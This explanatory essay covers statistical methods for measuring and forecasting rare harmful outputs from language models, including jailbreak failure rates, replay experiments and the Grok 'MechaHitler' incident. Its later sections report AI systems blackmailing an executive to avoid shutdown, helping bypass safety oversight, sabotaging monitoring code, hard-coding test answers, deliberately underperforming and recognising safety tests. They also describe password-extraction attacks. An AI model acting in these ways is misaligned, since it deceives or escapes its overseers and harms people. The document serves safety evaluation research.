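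### When the judge is wrong more often than the model

All these methods count whatever the judge flags as a failure. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. A million runs will contain about one real failure and 1,000 false alarms. A tester who trusts the judge will report a rate about 1,000 times too high, and each flagged answer will have about a 0.1% chance of being a real failure.

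False alarms also build up when a test samples a prompt many times and looks for any failure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. A judge counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. Every request had at least one such answer, but manual inspection found real successes for about 42% of the requests.

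Angell and colleagues used a better judge, but they ran each request 10,000 times. If the judge had wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have shown a "failure" even if the model never failed. Only 17.9% of Olmo-3-7B's requests had a flagged answer, so the judge's average false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers was probably no higher than about two in 100,000. That rate is too low to explain the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the judge may have made more mistakes on Llama's answers, since models word their refusals differently.

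A second, more careful review of the flagged answers can remove most false alarms. At two minutes each, one person could read 1,000 answers in about 33 hours. The reviewer has to be very accurate, because wrongly confirming just 1% of the false alarms would leave ten of them alongside the one real failure. A second automated judge may be cheaper, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

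Reviewing flagged answers cannot recover failures that the first judge missed. If the judge misses half of them, the final estimate will be half the true rate, however good the reviewer is. Reading a random sample of unflagged answers hardly helps, because a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 0.5% chance of including a missed failure. A tester can instead give the judge answers already known to be failures and count how many it catches. An altered model can supply these answers, although its failures may be easier to recognise than the real model's. Making the first judge more sensitive reduces the number of failures it misses but produces more false alarms to review.

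Importance sampling does not remove the judge's errors, but it can make the worst ones easier to find. In the earlier example, about 250 of the 500 draws were harmless. The altered model gives harmless answers about half as often as the real model does, so the harmless draws have an average weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a typical failure. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, there is a 22% chance that it flags at least one of these draws, and a single false alarm with that weight would raise the estimate from 0.0001 to about 0.004. A reviewer should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights first. Some may be real failures of a kind that the altered model rarely produces, like answer B, and these are as important to find as the false alarms.

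Small audits of a judge reveal little about errors this rare. Broadwater used GPT-4o mini to judge 72,620 answers and checked a random 100 by hand. Even if all 100 judgements had been right, the error rate could have been as high as 3%. Broadwater recommends checking more of the borderline cases, especially those between a clear refusal and an evasive answer, where the judgement most affects the failure rate.

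### The same question in other words

Even an exact failure rate applies only to one wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. They used importance sampling to estimate the failure rate for each paraphrase, and many rates differed from the original wording's by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

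The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, so the researchers checked with ordinary runs. For 100 requests, they ran both the original and its worst paraphrase 100 times.

| Model | Original wordings with at least one failure | Worst paraphrases with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The large differences were therefore not just estimation errors, so the exact text matters when a tester investigates a reported failure. If someone reconstructs a user's prompt from memory and runs it 100,000 times without a failure, the original may still fail one time in five.

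A single wording can also account for almost all of the risk. Even if the other 24 paraphrases of the xenophobia request never produced a harmful answer from Phi-4, a user who picked one of the 25 at random would still get one about 0.8% of the time, roughly 8,000 times the rate for the original wording.

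## Can a small test forecast the worst failures in deployment?

A model's failure rates on 1,000 test prompts will probably differ by many orders of magnitude. Users will send far more than 1,000 prompts, and some will almost certainly have higher failure rates than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how much higher by measuring how quickly the highest failure rate rises as a test includes more prompts, then extending the trend to the number of prompts in deployment. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares this to taking a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and working out how cold it is further down.

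### From 1,000 prompts to 100,000

The tester first measures each prompt's failure rate p and converts it to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher failure rate gives a higher score. A rate of one in a billion scores −3.03, one in a million scores −2.63, and 50% scores 0.37.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is about 1/1,000 at the highest score, 2/1,000 at the second highest, and so on. The tester plots log S against ψ for the ten highest scores and fits a straight line:

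log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach the higher scores. Let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in n reaches. At that score S is 1/n, so

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper has a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line above and appears to be a mistake.) The forecast failure rate is then exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose the 1-in-100 prompt, whose failure rate only 1% of prompts match or exceed, fails at a rate of 10^−9, and the 1-in-1,000 prompt fails at a rate of 10^−6. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −21.8. As a shortcut, we can use the fact that every tenfold increase in n raises ψ by the same amount on a straight line, which multiplies the exponent of the failure rate by the same factor. Here that factor is 2/3, because the exponent went from −9 to −6.

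| Prompt | Failure rate | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^−9 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−6 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^−4 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1 billion | 30% | forecast |

Averaged over all prompts, the same line gives a base rate of about one failure in 7.5 million runs, or 130 a day for a model that runs a billion times a day. Almost all of these failures come from prompts rarer than 1 in 1,000, and nearly two thirds from prompts rarer than 1 in 100,000. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures, and the rule of three would then put the base rate below 0.3%. The forecast from the line is far more specific, but it depends on the assumption that the line stays straight.

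That assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum tends towards one of three shapes. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which log S is almost a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with the training of language models, where errors fall predictably as training increases. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that failure rates follow the line.

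### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract information about it from a model. Jones and colleagues used small samples of these prompts to forecast results for much larger samples. They compared their method with a baseline that assumes the scores of all prompts follow a normal distribution, and so extrapolates from typical prompts instead of the worst ones. Errors are on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

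| Quantity forecast | Mean log error | Mean log error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts that fail more often than a set threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure when each prompt runs once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst prompt, an error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Larger tests gave better forecasts. With 90,000 prompts instead of 900, 86% were within a factor of ten. The researchers also found that the chance of at least one failure could be high even when no single prompt was likely to fail.

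Much of this experiment measured harm only indirectly. The "failure" was usually one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. The model's token probabilities give the chance of that exact sentence without sampling, so the researchers could work with extremely small rates. They plot the worst prompts' rates on a scale that goes down to 10^−40, where even a thousandfold error has no practical importance. To measure the share of prompts above a threshold, they used the probability of one key word after the sentence's opening words. A model can give the same information in many other ways, so its true failure rate may be much higher than the rate for one sentence.

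A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts per substance, and counted the answers that contained the key word. The forecast's mean log error for the worst prompt was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that no later prompt would be worse than the worst one tested gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about three. When no tested prompt failed more than half the time but a later one did, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases. But 500 answers are too few to measure a rate far below 1 in 500, so this experiment provides little evidence about very rare failures. A key word can also appear in a harmless answer, such as a safety warning.

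The method also worked when no one was attacking the model. The researchers generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions such as whether it would accept a temporary shutdown. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When none of the tested instructions had pushed that probability above 50%, the error was 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

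### Why forecasts are usually too high and sometimes far too low

Schwarzer and Niekum show in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) that the method typically overestimates, even if the true line is straight. The ten highest scores scatter randomly around that line, which tends to make the fitted line too shallow, so it reaches any given rarity at too high a score. They calculated the average size of this error for different tests. In the worked example, an error of that average size would turn a true rate of 0.2% for the 1-in-100,000 prompt into a forecast of about 1.4%.

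Any curvature in the line can add to this error or offset it. The maximum of a normal distribution also tends towards the Gumbel shape, but so slowly that its log S still curves downwards at high values. A straight line would therefore overestimate the worst scores, which is at least the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

The forecast can be much too low if the test misses a rare group of dangerous prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a jailbreak that works far better than the others. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while 100,000 prompts in deployment will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the other prompts, and the results give no sign that anything is missing. The lake comparison has the same weakness, since many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly.

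Schwarzer and Niekum built a case like this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They gave the model a password and instructed it never to reveal the password. Most prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, and a few contained text that an algorithm had optimised to extract it. In one illustration, the forecast failure rate for the worst prompt was 35%, but the actual rate was 93%.

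As a remedy, they propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. The first version often achieved this by making many prompts riskier, so they blocked any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk. With this safeguard, the squared forecast error for new passwords fell about 60-fold. In a smaller trial on an 8-billion-parameter model, where forecasts were better to begin with, it fell only 1.4-fold. The training included optimised attacks on other passwords, so these results are no evidence that it would help with a kind of attack the developer has never seen.

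Real conversations do not all follow the same pattern either. Schwarzer and Niekum used samples of 5,000 from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, to forecast the highest values among 50,000. For length and toxicity, the forecasts were too high by more than the scatter would explain, probably because these measures have a ceiling and the straight line continues past it. Forecasts of how improbable a whole reply was, as measured with Qwen3-0.6B, were too low on average. For most measures, larger samples did not bring the error closer to what the theory predicts for a straight line. None of the measures records severe harm, so the shape of the line for severe failures in ordinary use is still unknown.

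### When the same prompt always gets the same answer

Jones and colleagues' method depends on prompts having failure rates strictly between 0 and 1. If a model always picks the most likely token and its calculations are exactly repeatable, each prompt either always produces a failure or never does, so the method has no gradual rise to extrapolate. Failures are then rare only if the prompts that cause them are rare. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, before the forecasting method appeared.

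"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. Each input was a string of tokens chosen at random from one of eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish text. The methods estimated the probability of a harmless event, that the model would pick a particular token next. For each model and source, the researchers ran 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

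One approach was to apply importance sampling to the choice of inputs instead of to the model. Another was to record the model's internal activity on 65,000 random inputs and split each record into two parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial records, some of which lead to the target token even if no real input in the sample did. The method is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, which was not quite true.

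Importance sampling did modestly better. On the four-layer model, its best version had an average error score of 1.48, compared with 2.16 for recombination and 2.62 for always guessing the same number. An estimate scores 1.48 if it is about four times too low or 11 times too high, and 2.62 if it is about five times too low or 36 times too high. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using known true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

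They remained interested in recombination because importance sampling requires finding an input that causes the event, and sometimes nobody can find one. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if you treat the output as random. A similar method for language models could in principle estimate the probability of a failure that no test prompt had triggered.

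Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested another approach on the same three models. Multilevel splitting replaces one tiny probability with a chain of larger ones:

P(event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(event, given the last level)

The levels measure how close the model's internal activity is to producing the target token. The method starts with 2,000 records of activity from random inputs and sets the first level so that 40% of them pass. It discards the rest, copies those that passed until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy at random without letting it fall below the level. It then sets a higher level and repeats the process until the target token ranks first. About 23 rounds at a 40% pass rate multiply to a probability of roughly one in a billion, so there is no need to wait for a one-in-a-billion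 event to occur by chance.

In these tests, importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Recombination avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted more heavily, recombination did better because it usually overestimated. A developer mainly worried about catastrophe might therefore reasonably choose recombination, despite its larger bias.

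The splitting method draws its records from a distribution fitted to the model's internal activity, so some records may not correspond to any text a user could type. Both papers studied single tokens, random inputs and models far smaller than those in public use, and neither measured harmful answers or harmful actions by an agent.

### Which failures are now measurable

Statistics can be useful even when failures are rare. The failure rates of 1,000 prompts may show a clear upward trend before any of the prompts has produced a failure. Testers can then forecast failures from the kinds of prompts in the test, if they can measure very small failure rates on those prompts.

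How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had measured. A developer who measured a million prompts from real use could forecast for a billion, about a day's traffic for the largest services, without exceeding that ratio. Forecasting for a billion from only 1,000 prompts would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

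Measurements based on fixed sentences take little compute, but to forecast real harm the developer needs each prompt's full failure rate. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which could supply these rates, though any errors in them would carry over into the forecast. False alarms could be especially damaging. If a judge wrongly flags one answer in 10,000, every prompt will appear to fail at least that often. The ten highest scores may then look almost the same, and the forecast will show hardly any rise.

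A test still can't forecast failures from kinds of prompts it doesn't include. For example, extrapolating from a test of single questions can't predict what happens in a long conversation like Kevin Roose's with Bing. The rule of three applies to groups of prompts as well as to failures. If a dangerous group makes up one prompt in a million, a test needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including even one from that group. The mix of prompts also changes after release, as attackers change their methods and people find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate their forecasts remain when this happens.

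They do suggest updating the forecast during deployment to include new kinds of prompts as they arrive. This could give a useful warning. A dangerous prompt with a 5% failure rate still gets a safe answer 19 times out of 20, so a developer who measures the failure rates of incoming prompts has a good chance of finding a new dangerous group before it has caused any harm.

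## Can re-running a harmful output show what caused it?

An AI developer with a full record of a failure can re-run it thousands of times in isolation, with and without the suspected cause. Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers deletes a customer database. Its standing instructions include the line "Finish every task without asking for confirmation", and the engineers suspect that this line caused the deletion.

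### A protocol for replaying one failure

The engineers first save everything the agent had in its context before the deletion, along with the exact model version, settings and software. They also need the recorded results of every tool the agent used, because a live tool may return something different later. In July 2025, xAI said that when users asked its chatbot Grok 4 for its surname, it had searched the web and found a viral meme about an earlier Grok failure (quoted in Willison, 2025). A replay with live web search could similarly find news reports about the incident under investigation.

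Next, investigators rerun the saved context many times, unchanged, to estimate how often the failure recurs. They exclude the original failure from this count because it prompted the investigation.

For the dechallenge, investigators delete the line suspected of causing the harmful output and run the context again. For the rechallenge, they put the line back. Since nothing carries over between fresh contexts, putting the line back recreates the original context, so the two steps amount to one comparison between runs with the line and runs without it.

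A third arm, the placebo, replaces the line with neutral text of the same length, such as a sentence about date formats. Deleting a line shortens the context and moves everything after it, and the placebo arm shows whether those changes affect the output. The SAMSON statin trial gave participants bottles of statin, bottles of placebo and empty bottles for much the same reason.

The engineers run the arms in random order, in case an update changes the model partway through. They also hide the instructions from the judge, because reading the suspected line might make the judge more likely to call a deletion harmful.

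Re-running a context with and without one element is established practice. Huang and Zhang did this with lines of pushback from users, and Anthropic did it with the instructions for Claude Code. The equal-length placebo, the random order and the blinded judge are extrapolations from drug trials. They add little work, because a program can shuffle the runs and strip out the instructions.

### How many runs a dechallenge needs

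Suppose the arms with and without the line are the same size. If the line has no effect, each failure is equally likely to occur in either arm, like a coin toss. The chance that all k failures occur in the arm with the line is then

2^(−k)

With five failures, this probability is 1/32, or about 0.031. But a line can also prevent failures, so the engineers should also count the opposite result, with every failure in the other arm. That doubles the probability to 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With six failures, the two-sided probability is 2/64, or about 0.031, so six failures against none is the smallest result that passes.

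If the original context fails once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs 60,000 runs in each arm to expect six failures from that context. The actual count will be below six almost half the time, so a careful tester would plan for more runs.

| Failure rate with the line | Runs per arm to expect six failures | Runs per arm for a 90% chance of at least six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 600 | 930 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60,000 | 93,000 |
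| 1 in 1 million | 6 million | 9.3 million |

These figures apply only if the failure never happens without the line. If it happens once without the line, the total number of failures needed rises from six to nine, eight with the line and one without. Adding a placebo arm increases the number of runs by half.

A clear result shows how a line in the context affects the failure rate, but it may not explain the particular run that started the investigation. Suppose the failure rate is 4 in 10,000 with the line and 1 in 10,000 without it. If the line never prevents a failure, it accounts for three quarters of the failures in that context. Nobody can tell whether the recorded deletion was one of these or would have happened without the line, but the engineers would have good reason to remove the line either way.

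### Finding causes with thirty runs

Most published replays study much more common behaviour, for which small samples are enough. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated investigator called CHIVE. It runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers, proposes causes, and tests them with 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

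In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Other names that suggest a range, "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The comparison is well controlled because renaming the parameters doesn't change the calculation.

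In another investigation, a model had helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review and legal oversight. CHIVE traced this to a line in the standing instructions that told the model to be "direct, honest, and bold".

Thirty runs per arm are far too few for rare failures. If the edited prompt produces none, the original has to fail at least six times in 30, a 20% failure rate, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 runs has only a 0.3% chance of failing even once in 30 runs.

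Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether an investigator could predict an edit's effect from the model's internal activity. They gave another AI model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that describe internal activity in words did not improve its predictions, so for now an investigator has to run an edit to learn its effect. The tools' descriptions usually included both the edited concept and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. One tool produced an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

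### Restarting partway through

A rare failure may become common after a certain point in a run. Suppose the server agent considers deleting the database once in 1,000 runs, and then goes ahead one time in ten. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but if the engineers restart each run just after the agent considers deletion, they need only 60 runs per arm to expect six failures. However, these runs cannot show whether the suspected line made the agent consider deletion.

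Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, restarted runs in this way to study reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act. In a fictional scenario, the model handles email for a company. The emails reveal that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe the model at 5 pm and is having an affair. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. They had the model write 100 new continuations starting at each sentence, then compared the outcomes when it wrote something with a different meaning with the outcomes when the original sentence stayed.

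The models often returned to a deleted idea a few sentences later, which could make an important idea look irrelevant. The researchers therefore repeated the deletion until the idea stopped reappearing, and counted how many rounds that took. They measured the idea's effect using only the continuations in which it never reappeared.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, usually within one to four rounds. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For comparison, a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 54% would score about 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

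These results count against self-preservation as the motive, though someone who read a single transcript might well have inferred it. They don't rule it out, because the emails announcing the shutdown were still in the model's context after the researchers removed its statements about survival. Macar and colleagues also acknowledge that a motive could operate inside a model without appearing in its text.

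### Edits that hide a cause

*Thought Branches* also shows how an experiment can miss a real cause. The researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. They wrote some of these themselves and copied others from different models or from the same model's other runs. The insertions barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. In one transcript, they inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model went straight on to discuss who held the keycard to the server room.

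The effects were much larger when the model produced the sentence itself. To get such sentences, the researchers sampled many continuations at the chosen point and kept those that expressed the intended meaning. Some of these reduced blackmail by as much as 100%. An investigator who tests a suspected thought by typing in its opposite could therefore wrongly conclude that the thought had no influence.

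It is less clear why the model's own sentences worked better. In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored 24.5% of the handwritten insertions and 11.4% of their own. But nearly equal shares, 64.7% and 67.4%, visibly changed the plan in the next few lines, so the immediate reaction explains little of the difference in outcomes. Whether the inserted text is handwritten probably matters less for edits to instructions or emails, which the model did not write.

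Deleting a cause after it has shaped the model's reasoning can also hide its effect. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and gave the model longer and longer parts of that reasoning. The more of this reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer.

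The hint's influence had carried over into the reasoning. If the engineers remove the suspected line from the server agent's instructions but keep the reasoning the agent wrote with that line in place, the agent may still delete the database, and the line will seem not to have been the cause even if it was. They have to remove the line and then have the agent regenerate everything that came after it.

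### Confusion or intent

Finding the text that triggers a failure may not show why the model responded to it that way. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a company that catches its coding agent putting a bug into the code that monitors the agent. The agent may be scheming to escape oversight or may have made an ordinary mistake, and each would need a different remedy.

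*Model Incrimination* proposes reading the chain of thought in such cases to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing the agent's environment. The chain of thought can be useful even if it misstates the real cause, because it is used only to suggest what to test.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that often cheated on a programming task by writing the answers to the test cases directly into its code. When the researchers made it note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They concluded that the model had shown poor judgement and had not been trying to cheat. But besides reminding the model of the rule, the notes indicated that someone cared about it and might be checking, so a model that cheats only when unobserved might have stopped too.

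In another environment, the documentation described what would happen if the model scored too well on a maths test. DeepSeek R1 often did badly on purpose, and its chain of thought suggested that it had read the documentation as an instruction to do so. Deleting the documentation could show that the text triggered the poor scores, but not whether the model was protecting itself or thought it was following orders.

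### How xAI investigated Grok

On July 8, 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". People first suspected a line that xAI had added to Grok's instructions the previous weekend. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the line instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI removed the line on July 8.

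Later that week, xAI blamed a different set of instructions. It said that a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 had caused the failure by restoring old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. They remained active for 16 hours, until xAI took the bot offline. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement at length, and the Dutch web page *groks instructies* reproduces it in full, including its list of 11 restored instructions.

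To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes part of a system to see what changes, so this was a form of dechallenge. The company identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused.

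xAI deleted all 11 instructions, removed the code that had restored them and reworked the surrounding system. It then simulated the posts and threads that had set off the harmful replies, to confirm that the problem was gone. So after a real and severe failure, a company did use several steps of the replay protocol.

The statement does not disclose how often Grok failed with all 11 instructions, how often it failed after xAI removed each one, how many runs the company used or how it judged them. These numbers matter because testing many instructions raises the chance of a false positive. If none of the 11 has any effect and each is tested at the 5% threshold, there is up to a 43% chance that at least one will appear to cause the failures. Dividing the threshold by 11 keeps that chance to 5% at most, but implicating an instruction then takes nine failures with it and none without it, instead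 of six and none.

Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the work. The statement gives one of the three lines in two versions, "You tell like it is" and "You tell it like it is". The difference could matter because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Senator Jacky Rosen, who led one of the letters to xAI about the posts, later complained that the company had "failed to answer any of our questions", according to her office.

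The fact that the posts stopped is weak evidence about the cause, because xAI had removed the line that people first suspected, shut the bot down, deleted 11 other instructions and changed the software. Many of the flupirtine patients had also stopped several drugs at once. The evidence for blaming the three lines is the unpublished ablations and the timing of the update. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references appeared unprompted. Echoing other people's posts does not explain those well, although the line about causing offence might.

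### Causes that work only together

xAI did not explain whether each of its three lines was harmful alone. If causes interact, removing one at a time can give misleading results in two opposite ways. Suppose there are two suspected lines, A and B:

| Lines in the context | Failures if both lines are needed | Failures if either line is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes |
| A only | No | Yes |
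| B only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

If the failures require both line A and line B, deleting either one stops them, so whichever line the tester deletes first will look like the whole cause. If either line is enough to cause the failures, deleting only one changes nothing, and a tester who tries each separately will wrongly conclude that neither matters. The tester can avoid both mistakes by comparing the original context with three others: one without A, one without B and one without either.

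Each additional instruction tested doubles the number of arms, so testing all combinations of 11 instructions would take 2,048 arms. A tester can usually manage with fewer. Deleting all the suspected lines together shows whether the cause is among them, and adding each one back alone shows whether it is enough to produce the harmful output. For Grok, one informative arm would have contained the three lines blamed for the output without the other eight.

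The thread was also part of the context. If xAI's explanation is right, the instruction to mirror a post's tone did the most damage when the post was already hateful. The hateful post would then be a cause too, though xAI could control its instructions much more easily than what people write on X. A test of the instruction that used only polite posts could have missed the harm entirely.

### Changing more than the suspected line

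Any edit changes several things at once. Deleting a sentence may remove the only mention of a file, make the instructions less formal or change the wording enough to alter the failure rate. Before testing the interpretability tools, Karvonen and colleagues filtered out experiments that changed several variables at once. They also excluded behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason after small edits, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna.

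A single placebo sentence gives only partial protection because it may have effects of its own. The engineers could use several, or delete other passages for comparison. For example, they could choose 19 unsuspected passages of about the same length as the suspected line, then delete each of the 20 passages, including the suspected line, in a separate arm. If the suspected line were no different from the others, deleting it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest fall in failures. The randomisation test for N-of-1 trials uses the same reasoning, with treatment periods instead of passages. Testing this many passages multiplies the number of runs, so it is practical mainly for failures that recur often.

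### The trigger and the training

xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the incident involved "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning", as Jewish Insider reported. The lawmakers' letter, reproduced in Rep. Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm*, had asked about such changes. But the lawmakers had also asked why people should not conclude that Grok's posts reflected patterns already present in its training data and parameters.

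Lim's account and the lawmakers' suspicion could both be correct. An allergic reaction to penicillin requires both the drug and an immune system that reacts to it, and giving or withholding the drug does not show how the patient became allergic. Similarly, the old instructions could have triggered the posts while Grok's training made it capable of writing them. Experts quoted in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) said both had probably played a part. Grok had learned partly from posts on X, but a researcher quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* pointed out that nobody could judge the effect of the training data without knowing what was in it.

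Replaying one model cannot show whether its training caused a harmful output, because every arm uses the same parameters. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations do not cover the training data behind a behaviour. A developer could run the same instructions and threads on other models, or on copies saved at earlier stages of training. If only some of them produced praise for Hitler, the difference would have to come from the models. To find which training data were responsible, the developer would have to train new versions without the suspected material, which costs far more than deleting a line from a prompt.

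The distinction also affects how much a repair achieves. xAI removed one trigger from one product by deleting the old instructions. The model's parameters stayed the same, so similar instructions from a user or another company could still have triggered the same behaviour.

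## Can a model be kept from knowing that it is being re-tested?

Participants in a blinded drug trial know that they are in a trial but not which tablet they are taking. SAMSON's participants knew they were in a trial during both statin and placebo months, so that knowledge could not favour either tablet. A model in a fresh context has no memory of earlier runs, so it can't recognise a test as a repeat. But it may recognise from the context that it is being tested, and may then act differently than it would with a real user. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

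A re-test is perfectly blind if engineers save the full context of a failure and run it unchanged on the same version of the model. The model can't treat the replay differently from the original because it receives exactly the same text. An inexact replay can contain clues that it is a test. For example, someone may have reconstructed the prompt from memory or removed a customer's name for privacy. If the model calls a tool during the replay, someone also has to supply a result, which may look made up.

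Clues that are equally strong in every arm don't bias a comparison. If the server agent's replay looks equally like a test with and without the suspected line, a difference between the arms is still due to the line. But if the agent never deletes anything when it recognises a test, both arms will show zero failures and the engineers will learn nothing about the line. The placebo can also be a clue, since a stray sentence about date formats may look odd in instructions about databases.

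### How testers measure evaluation awareness

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with introducing the term "evaluation awareness" and with showing that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to a lab called Neo Research and lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

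The most detailed figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. First, they showed a complete transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or a test. Second, a monitor searched the model's chain of thought for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or score the model.

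| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
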